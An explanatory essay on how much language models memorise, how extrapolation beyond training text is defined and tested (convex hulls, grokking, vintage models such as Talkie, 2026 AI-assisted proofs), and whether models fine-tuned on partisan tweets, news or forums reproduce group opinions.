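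### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of models by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The team calculated how many bits the strings contained and subtracted the bits needed to encode them using the model. The difference is the amount the model had stored. As the team added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

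The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The models were small, with at most 20 million parameters, and the figure depends on the set-up. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small models.

As an example of a modern model, Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. (This is only half a byte per token, so it probably refers to compressed text.) If the capacity figure holds at that size, the model could store

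8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

That is about 0.05% of the corpus, or 0.002 bits per token. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the share would be about 0.01%. The model therefore has to predict nearly all of its corpus from patterns that many documents share. In the team's experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and then memorised less as they learned more general patterns.

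At one byte per character, 3.6 gigabytes would still hold more than 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters. Compression would make room for more, and the model needs to store a passage only once even if it occurs thousands of times in the corpus. Compression and repetition also explain how GPT-J could have memorised about 8 gigabytes of text (1% of the Pile) with an estimated capacity of only 2.7 gigabytes.

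### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined which books models memorise. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the collection. For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2%. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. The team recovered a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book.

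Commercial assistants can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered four books almost whole from one 2025 model. Two of the four were still in copyright, though most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

Repetition outside the books seems to explain part of the unevenness. Models from several companies had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines often quoted online. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on one such book, it could complete only widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Repetition doesn't explain all of the unevenness, because models of similar size from different companies memorised very different amounts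 of the same book.

### One sentence, a thousand times

Language models are more likely to copy text that is repeated in the corpus, which may not reflect what most people think. Suppose a town is debating a bypass. One opponent writes "The bypass will kill the high street", and a thousand web pages reprint the sentence. A thousand residents each write one sentence in favour, all in their own words. Then 99.9% of the people who wrote support the bypass, but only 50% of the sentences in the corpus do.

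A perfect learner at temperature 1 would reproduce the corpus, so it would oppose the bypass half the time. Its output would be at a total-variation distance of 0.499 from the writers' views, even though it had learned the text without error.

Lower temperatures make the mismatch worse, because the opponent's words are always the same. Suppose the residents' sentences begin with ten different words, each used by a hundred people, and none of them is "The". The first word is then "The" with a probability of 0.5, while each of the other ten has a probability of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares these probabilities and rescales them:

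0.5² / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 0.25 / 0.275 = 0.91

Once the model has chosen "The", it always completes the opponent's sentence. It would therefore oppose the bypass 91% of the time, and every time under greedy decoding. The residents lose support only because they phrased their view in different ways.

A test with true openings would easily find the opponent's sentence in the model, but probably none of the residents' sentences. The model may still have learned from the residents, because a thousand different arguments for a bypass are good material for learning how supporters think, and it could use them to write a new argument. But a pollster who counted the model's answers would still get the wrong result.

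Developers often remove duplicates before training. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely recite passages that occur only a few times, although removing duplicates doesn't prevent all memorisation. In the bypass example, removing duplicates would work very well, leaving one sentence against and a thousand in favour. But if a thousand opponents had each posted the same campaign slogan, it would leave only one copy, as if one person had posted it. The text alone often doesn't show whether a repeated sentence represents one person or many. The same problem arises with copied tweets when a model is trained on partisans' tweets, and with poll results that many news sites reprint.

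## Can a model go beyond its training text, and how would one tell?

The patterns a language model learns from its training text can also apply to text that nobody has written yet, but researchers disagree about how widely they apply. They disagree partly over definitions. All agree that a model extrapolates when it succeeds outside the range of its training data, but they define that range in at least four ways, so the same answer can be inside it under one definition and outside it under another.

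### Four definitions of the range

The most exact definition is geometric. It treats every example as a point, with one coordinate for each number needed to describe it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation if it lies inside or on the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. In any number of dimensions, a point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points:

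x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ add up to 1

By this definition, nearly everything a language model does is extrapolation. To see why, take 1,000 random training points and one new point, and look at a single coordinate. The new point has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having the lowest value of all and the same chance of having the highest. It therefore lies within the observed range with a probability of 999/1001, or about 0.998. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of lying within the range on all d of them is

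(999/1001)ᵈ

The probability that a new point falls within the range on every coordinate is 0.82 for 100 coordinates and about 0.22 for 768, the number of values the smallest GPT-2 uses to represent a token. Even a point within every range may be outside the hull, because the hull fills only part of the box the ranges form.

The probability of being inside the hull itself falls much faster. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), reproduces and explains the paper's simulations. In two dimensions, 10 training points give a new point a roughly 50% chance of being in the hull, but in seven dimensions it takes more than 250 to reach the same chance. Balestriero and colleagues also quote a theorem in which the number needed grows as 2^(d/2)/d when the number of dimensions, d, is large. For 100 dimensions the formula gives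 about 11 trillion points, which is probably too low, since it gives fewer than two for seven dimensions.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from the fact that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume is near its boundary. In a 768-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume. A new point will almost certainly be near the edge, with few training points beyond it.

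Real data behave in the same way. A trained image network represents a photograph with 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues took random selections of those numbers and checked whether new photographs were in the hull of a million training photographs. With 10 numbers, 90% of the new photographs were inside. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image networks still work well on new photographs, so the researchers conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate whether a model will succeed. The definition is therefore also useless for judging a simulated poll, because a generated complaint about cold soup and a correct election forecast would both count as extrapolation.

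François Chollet, an AI researcher, prefers to measure the range of the training data along the learned manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which natural data are thought to lie. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, contrasts this with using the convex hull. If the training points are the twelve hour marks on a clock face, their hull is a twelve-sided polygon, and the point on the rim midway between twelve and one is just outside it. Along the rim, that point is between two training points, so Chollet would call this interpolation. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions by neural networks are outside the hull but close to the manifold. The drawback of Chollet's definition is that nobody can inspect the manifold of human writing, so after a model succeeds, a critic can always say that the answer must have been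 on it.

A third definition uses the support of the training distribution, which is everything the data source has a nonzero probability of producing. This works better for artificial puzzles, where the experimenter decides what to leave out, than for web text, where people could write almost anything. In practice, researchers often remove a phrase or topic from the corpus and treat it as outside the support, as Feldman and colleagues did with "vegetarian options".

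The last definition requires a model to use a rule that no training example states. Freeborn gives a historical parallel. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had accurate records of the position of Mars and could predict later positions by interpolating. Johannes Kepler found a rule that was not in any of Brahe's records, that the orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and could derive the positions from it.

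Freeborn makes the idea of finding a rule more precise by using description lengths. If L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, H is a rule, and L(D | H) is the number of bits still needed once the rule is known, then the rule captures a pattern if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

A model that memorises everything saves no bits. But saving bits doesn't show that a model can go beyond its training data, because it can save them with a shortcut that happens to work on that data, such as recognising an animal by the background of the photograph.

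The choice of coordinates matters for all these definitions. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this looks like a failure to interpolate. In binary notation, every even number ends in 0, so no training example ended in 1, and returning an odd number correctly requires extrapolation.

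### From recalling sums to computing them

Arithmetic is useful for testing whether a model has learned a rule, because researchers can list every possible sum and choose which ones to withhold. The best-known result is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A typical experiment uses clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A small network trains on some of the pairs of numbers. It soon answers all of these correctly but does badly on the withheld pairs, as if it had memorised a table. After much more training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the withheld pairs suddenly rises.

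Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of such a network in 2023 and found out what had replaced the table. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and addition as rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as

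cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The calculation works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the network's training data. Freeborn says a common explanation for the change is that training methods favour simple solutions, and one calculation is simpler than a large table.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, warn against calling the result an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The network has learned a rule that no training example states, but it approximates the equations with fixed numbers, so it can't switch to a clock with a different number of hours, as a computer program could.

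To test where the edge of the range lies, Maltoni and Ferrara trained small language models to add and multiply whole numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary. Similar sums can have very different answers in this notation. For example, 1 + 126 is 01111111 and 1 + 127 is 10000000, so changing one binary digit of the question changes all eight digits of the answer. A model can't get such answers right by smoothly adjusting the answers to similar questions.

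The team withheld 4,096 of the 16,384 possible pairs of numbers, choosing them a different way each time. The first set was random. The second was a region of token space, made up of the pairs whose digits were most similar to one chosen string. The third was a region of value space, in which both numbers were between 32 and 95.

| Withheld pairs | Correct, addition | Correct, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
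| Random selection | 100% | 98.9% |
| Region of token space | 100% | 97.5% |
| Region of value space | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Withholding similar strings made little difference, but withholding similar values caused a clear drop. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the model converts the digits into an internal representation of the numbers' values, does the calculation there, and converts the result back into digits. Pairs with similar digits are scattered across the range of values, so removing them leaves only small gaps, whereas removing a block of similar values leaves one large gap. Measurements inside the model give this explanation some support for addition. In the third of the six layers that produce the answer, the internal representation tracked the answer's value much better than its digits, while in the first and last layers it tracked the digits better.

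The paper describes the last test as extrapolation, but by the convex-hull definition it is interpolation in value space, because training examples surround the withheld block. In token space, every withheld pair in all three tests is extrapolation, because strings of binary digits are the corners of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. The accuracies fit the value-space classification, so predicting when a model will fail requires knowing how it represents its input. This is much harder to find out for political opinions than for numbers.

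A control experiment makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The model learned real addition in fewer than 50 passes through the data, but when Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the correct answers with random ones, it needed 1,000 passes to learn 87.8% of them. The model learned to compute the real answers because that was easier than memorising them, not because it lacked room. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, its 701,000 parameters could hold the training answers about 25 times over.

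### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can completely control what a small arithmetic model is trained on, but the model learns only one task. A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, offers some of the same control for general language. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages.

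Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so the team tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, followed by a new problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they slowly improved with scale. All their correct solutions were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

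In the most interesting success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but there are few plausible ways to change one character, and a model with 100 attempts could find the correct one with little understanding. People also wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1930, so the model was applying a familiar idea in a new notation that the prompt had shown it.

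ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* later fine-tuned both models on the same 100,000 records of software agents at work. The vintage model then solved 4.48% of 446 real programming problems, and its modern twin solved 5.75%. The margins of error are 0.69 and 1.04 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The vintage model's score is surprisingly good for a model that began with text from before 1931, but the fine-tuning gave it a large amount of modern code, so the test doesn't measure whether it can go beyond its training text. The similar scores suggest that old text prepares a model to learn programming about as well as web text does, at least at this low level of skill.

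The comparison between the twins is biased against the vintage model, because all its text came from scans of printed pages and the software that reads scans makes many errors. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So some of Talkie's weakness may come from garbled text. Another part comes from the tests, since removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on standard benchmarks. The twins performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

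The corpus also contains some text from after its cutoff date, because some documents are misdated and some old books have modern introductions. The team filtered the text for anachronisms, but Talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Probably little Python got in this way, since the model could do so little with it. But a researcher who used Talkie to predict the politics of the 1940s would have to rule out that its training text described them.

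Talkie can also show how quickly a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. Levine and colleagues measured how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss per byte of text rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several vintage models on text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie's base model needed 1.14 bits per byte for the earlier text and 1.61 for the later, an increase of 41%. A model with a cutoff of 1875 had an increase of only 19%, but it predicted later text worse than Talkie did, at 1.96 bits, and needed 1.65 even for text from its own period. It makes sense that these increases are moderate, because grammar and most vocabulary change slowly. Only a small part of the text is what a pollster would want to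 predict, such as how people reacted to a new event.

The writer Robin Sloan proposed a harder test, which is whether a model can make a connection that Claude Shannon made in the late 1930s. Shannon's master's thesis showed that electric circuits can carry out George Boole's logic, which only required connecting two things people already knew about. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (Sloan, 2026), Talkie is asked whether circuits and Boole's logic might correspond, and answers "I think not". Sloan admits that this isn't a fair test, because Talkie has no training in working through a problem at length. It was also a single question to a chat version whose post-training used ratings and conversations from a modern model, Claude. Still, if a larger vintage model made Shannon's connection without hints, that would be much better evidence of extrapolation than a changed plus sign.

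### Better chess than the players in the corpus

A model can also outperform everyone who wrote its training text without discovering a new rule. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games. One model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 (beginner level), played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero.

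The explanation is a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, while the rest divide equally among four bad ones, at 15% each. A model that has learned these proportions and samples at temperature 1 will play the best move 40% of the time, just like the players. At a temperature of 0.5, it plays the best move 64% of the time, because

0.4² / (0.4² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

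At a temperature of 0.1, the figure is 99.98%. Individual players make different mistakes, so their votes for wrong moves are spread out and the best move gets the most votes.

The method fails when most players make the same mistake, since a low temperature then makes the mistake certain. It also needs enough variety among the players. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed them, but the one trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not. The paper links this to less variety in the stronger players' moves.

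Whether this is extrapolation depends on what one measures. The model plays better than any of the players it was trained on, but each of its moves is one that many of those players would have chosen. A low temperature improves its chess because it makes the model choose less common moves less often, and those moves are mostly errors. In opinion research, the same setting would make the model less representative of the population, because less common opinions aren't errors and a poll should include them.

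### New combinations and new abilities

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such steps reflect rules that a model can apply to new problems. They trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles. One operation replaced each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and another moved the letters around within the string. They taught the models to write out the steps for some combinations of operations, then tested them on others.

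Performance was excellent on familiar combinations but very poor on sufficiently unfamiliar ones. It also fell when the strings were longer or shorter than in training. Some answers had sensible steps but a wrong result. A little fine-tuning on the new kind of puzzle fixed the problem. The authors interpret this as widening the range the model covers, not as giving it a general ability to reason.

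This is good evidence that a model can write fluent reasoning without having found a general rule, but it is weaker evidence about large models. Training on only a few letter puzzles does little to make a model learn an operation as a separate part it can reuse, while a web corpus contains many examples of people recombining methods. Zhao and colleagues controlled the corpus by excluding the variety that might make extrapolation possible.

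A related dispute concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Since the reward depends on the result and not on matching a human text, this stage could in principle teach a model something that is nowhere in its corpus. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that it mostly didn't. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

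pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance of solving the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 45%. With 100 attempts, the averages are 99.4% and 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the others.

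Two replies from 2025 challenge this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning. In its tests, the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts when answers counted only if the reasoning was also correct. For *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and they report that it learned to solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

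The distinction between sharpening and adding becomes less useful as problems get longer. A base model that gives every token some probability above zero could produce any text, and so any written solution, given unlimited attempts. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right with a probability of 99%. It will complete the whole solution about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the probability per step to 99.99%, it will succeed about nine times in ten. For anyone who needs the solution, that is a new ability, even if it can also be called sharpening.

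### The proofs of 2026

The mathematics of 2026 largely answers the objection that nearly every impressive answer from a language model might have a close relative in its training text. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

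No earlier proof existed, so Claude can't have recalled one. Other results from the same year also suggest that models can go beyond their training text. An example found with an AI model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao (2026) says in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. An AI proof from OpenAI settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes the proof's construction as completely new.

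Under the convex-hull definition, these proofs are extrapolation, but so is almost any other generated text. Chollet's definition gives no clear answer. A valid proof has to follow the same rules of inference as the proofs in the corpus, so it arguably lies on the same manifold, however far it is from any known example. The support definition has a similar problem, because a human mathematician could have written the proof, even though none had. The proofs most clearly qualify under the last definition, because the corpus contained the axioms and many useful theorems but not the new constructions or the chain of steps that led to the result. They also fit the plain meaning of extrapolation, since the models produced correct text on questions that nobody had answered in writing.

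The Riemann proof tells us less about what Claude could do alone, because a specialist chose the direction. It also can't show that learning to predict human text is enough for a model to extrapolate, because current models are also trained extensively with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Opinions have no proof checker

Checking helps a model in two ways that aren't available to a pollster. During training, it provides a reward that doesn't depend on what people have already written. During use, it lets the model retry after a failure. If a checker can confirm each of the 1,000 steps in the earlier example, a model with a 99% chance of getting each step right needs about 1,010 single-step attempts, because it can repeat a failed step without starting again. Real proofs are harder, since a valid step may not help complete the proof, but only one attempt has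 to produce a correct proof, and Lean can identify it.

A forecast of public opinion has no such test when it is made. If a model gives 100 different estimates of support for a new tax, one of them may well be correct, but nobody can tell which without asking the public. Pass@k would give a perfect score to a list of every whole percentage from 0 to 100, because the list would include the right one.

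Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be no evidence that a model can predict people's opinions, because opinions don't follow from axioms. Someone who knew everything people had written about taxes up to last month would still not know how they will react to a proposal that a popular politician attacks next week. A model can learn regularities in how people respond, and these may carry over to new proposals, but testing this requires comparing the model's answers with those of real people. The comparison should begin with the case most favourable to the model, in which its training text comes from the group whose views it is supposed to give.

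## Does a model trained on one group's writing answer as the group would?

A survey of voters records each person's party and opinions, so researchers can use it to check a model's answers in a way that tweets alone don't allow. In 2022 a team at MIT used such a survey to test models trained on partisans' tweets, and other researchers tried similar methods with YouTube comments, news articles and online forums. Their models are now obsolete, but most of the problems they had came from the text and the tests, so using larger models doesn't solve them.

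### Two parties on Twitter

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) started with about 1.07 million active American Twitter users and inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. A user who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones counted as a Democrat, and one who followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats counted as a Republican. The team chose these thresholds to bring the ratio between the groups close to the known ratio of Democrats to Republicans on Twitter. This produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans.

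The team collected tweets from January 2019 to 10 April 2020, discarded very short ones and kept 4.76 million from each party. They then fine-tuned two copies of the small version of GPT-2 used in the Yelp study, one on the Republican tweets and the other on the Democratic tweets, with ten passes through each set.

The comparison data came from a survey by the American National Election Studies. Between 10 and 18 April 2020, it asked 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. The tweets stop on the day the survey began, so the models can't have learned the survey's results from them.

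Jiang and colleagues turned each name into the opening of a tweet, such as "Joe Biden is the", and had each model complete it 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. A separate program scored every completion as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). They took the average of each model's scores as its party's stance on that name. The party with the more favourable stance was also the one whose survey respondents gave the higher average rating for 97.33% of the names, or about 29 out of 30, averaged over five runs.

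Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 names, so answering "Democrats" every time would score 70%. Averaging the tone of the real tweets that mentioned each name, or the surname for people, got 28 right. GPT-3, a larger model with no partisan fine-tuning, also got 28 right when its prompts began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The 97.33% came from the best of four prompt openings, and the other three scored between 84.67% and 96%. GPT-3's score was also the best of four. A lead of one name out of 30 could easily be due to chance.

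The models made errors where the parties nearly agreed. The fine-tuned models misjudged which party rated "White people" higher, where the parties' average ratings were only 5.9 points apart. GPT-3 made the same mistake for "Asian people", with a gap of 5.5 points, and for Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, with a gap of 8.4. Some answers are obvious without a model, such as which party prefers Donald Trump. A poll is most useful for close cases, and the survey contained few of them.

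The test also doesn't measure the size of the difference between the parties or any disagreement within them, although the models' output reflected some of that disagreement. When the Democratic model completed "Dr. Fauci is a", its most likely next word was "hero" (10.36%). The Republican model's top three words were "liar" (2.96%), "joke" (2.67%) and "hero" (2.13%). Comparing this mixture with the full distribution of Republican ratings would have shown whether it was accurate.

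Both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, very highly. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because Twitter users aren't typical of their parties. The keyword search supports this, since it ranked Yang first of the 16 public figures among Democrats and third among Republicans. The models seem to have learned the tweets correctly, so better training would not have fixed the problem.

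### Most of the generated tweets already existed

Jiang and colleagues also searched the training data for the tweets generated with their best opening, and found 64.93% of the Republican model's tweets and 69.56% of the Democratic model's. To reduce copying, they advise making fewer passes through the data and avoiding greedy decoding. The ten passes used in training are the more likely cause, because the team reports sampling at a temperature of 1, and greedy decoding would have produced the same tweet 1,000 times.

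Some of the matches may not be copies. A model can write that a politician is the worst without having memorised a particular tweet, and somebody has probably tweeted those exact words. A simple control would be to search for the Republican model's output in the Democratic tweets, which that model was not trained on. If many of its tweets also turned up there, they would be common phrases rather than memorised text.

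Copying weakens the claim that the method finds latent opinions, meaning views that a group holds but that a researcher can't find by reading what it wrote. If a generated tweet is already in the corpus, a keyword search could have found it, which may explain why the keyword search did almost as well as the models. Copying doesn't in itself make the poll less accurate, because a real tweet by a Republican is better evidence of what Republicans say than an invented one. But it does favour slogans that many people paste, as in the bypass example.

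One advantage the models had over the search was that they could connect different names for the same person without a list of alternatives. Searching for full names instead of surnames reduced the search's score from 93.33% to 86.67%, since few people write "Joe Biden" in full every time. Connecting names is useful interpolation, but it only helps to find opinions that people have already expressed.

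Scoring only the new tweets would show whether the models add anything else. A harder test would be to remove every tweet about one politician before training and then ask the models about that politician. If they still predicted the parties' ratings, they would have learned something about how partisans judge people.

### Comments, news and forums

Two years before CommunityLM, *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell) applied a similar method to YouTube comments about India's 2019 general election. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and gave it statements with a blank. BERT ranks the possible words by probability, so they could treat the ranking as a poll of the commenters and track it over time. They also compared the predictions for regional and national news channels. People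 who comment on news videos are a small, self-selected part of the Indian electorate, so even a ranking that matched the commenters' views exactly would need checking against a survey of voters.

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained models on what a group reads instead of what it writes. For each of several surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between March and June 2020, they fine-tuned BERT on the previous week's coronavirus news from one of four outlets: CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. They then used the model to predict the survey answers of people who named that outlet as their main source of news.

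One question asked whether closing most businesses was necessary to deal with the outbreak. The team rewrote it as a statement with a blank and calculated

score = probability of "necessary" after fine-tuning / probability of "necessary" before fine-tuning

The method adds up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required", because a model may split its probability among several words with the same meaning. Dividing by the original probability is meant to isolate the effect of the news.

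Across all answers and audiences, the scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the share of people who gave each answer, compared with 0.274 for BERT without fine-tuning, so the news clearly helped. But the scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the survey shares (the square of the correlation), so the method is far from replacing a survey. The correlation was higher for readers of the *New York Times* (0.54), 59% of whom got their news mainly online, than for the Fox News audience (0.38), 22% of whom did. The models for both audiences had trained on web articles, so it makes sense that they predicted web readers better.

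It's less clear how well the models distinguished the audiences. The correlation combines differences between questions with differences between audiences, and BERT reached 0.274 without any information about the audience. A model could do quite well by learning which answers were popular with everyone that week. Testing the claim about media diets requires checking whether the Fox model predicts how Fox viewers differ from NPR listeners on the same question.

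Most of these early models could only continue a text or fill in a blank. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) wanted models that could answer multiple-choice questions on behalf of a community. They used comments from eight Reddit forums, five about politics (including r/Liberal and r/Conservative) and three about dieting. They sorted the comments by topic and gave GPT-4o batches of 50 from each forum. GPT-4o then wrote a set of open questions and a separate set of multiple-choice questions, and answered both sets for each forum. The team fine-tuned two assistants on the open questions and answers and tested them on the multiple-choice ones.

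On political questions about topics missing from the fine-tuning data, the two fine-tuned models chose the expected answer 55.5% and 62.6% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. But the original assistants scored 54.9% and 64.2% when the prompt only named the forum. Across both subjects, with and without new topics, fine-tuning beat naming the forum by more than four points in only one of eight averages.

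GPT-4o wrote both the training material and the test answers, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of the comments. He et al. had people check some of these answers but didn't survey the forums' members. Each question also had only one correct answer per forum, which He et al. acknowledge leaves out members with minority views.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues used a better standard, the World Values Survey, and found that models fine-tuned on Reddit forums matched the distribution of human answers more closely than models given persona prompts. Training on a group's own writing therefore seems to help a model match the distribution of the group's answers, although a forum's users are only a rough stand-in for the survey's respondents.

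### Populations that can no longer answer

Researchers can check a model of living Republicans by putting the same questions to Republicans. They can't question the people of 1900, so a model trained on those people's writing is more tempting to use and harder to check. Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that historical models could serve as simulated participants in psychological research. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes their hope that such models would preserve the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training text.

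A modern model can also be asked to answer as a Victorian would, but its training text covers later events. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that instructing a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work, especially when that knowledge affects the answer indirectly. A vintage model avoids this problem, provided that its corpus contains no later text.

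Underwood and colleagues built a test of how well either kind of model can answer from a particular position in the past. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, textbooks, trial records and novels. Depending on the question, a model has to fill in missing text, write a passage or a line of dialogue, show knowledge of the period, or decline to answer when nobody at the time could have known the answer.

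Each question describes who is supposed to answer it. For example, one question is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, gave in a 1922 book. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong options comes from an 1882 British colonial commission, which credited Macaulay. Both answers are real views from the period, so knowing how people wrote at the time isn't enough to choose between them.

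The team used one of its two scoring methods for open-weight models, measuring whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, came first.

| Model | Missing text | Passages by a described writer | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
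| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

The modern twin is the fairest comparison, because it has the same design as Talkie and differs mainly in its training text. Part of Talkie's lead comes from style. Modern models often gave a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the authentic one, and some did worse than guessing. The results for Qwen suggest that style is easier to learn than a writer's point of view. Fine-tuning on period text raised its accuracy by nearly 28 points on missing text, but by only about 5 on passages by a described writer. Even Talkie chose the authentic passage only a quarter of the time.

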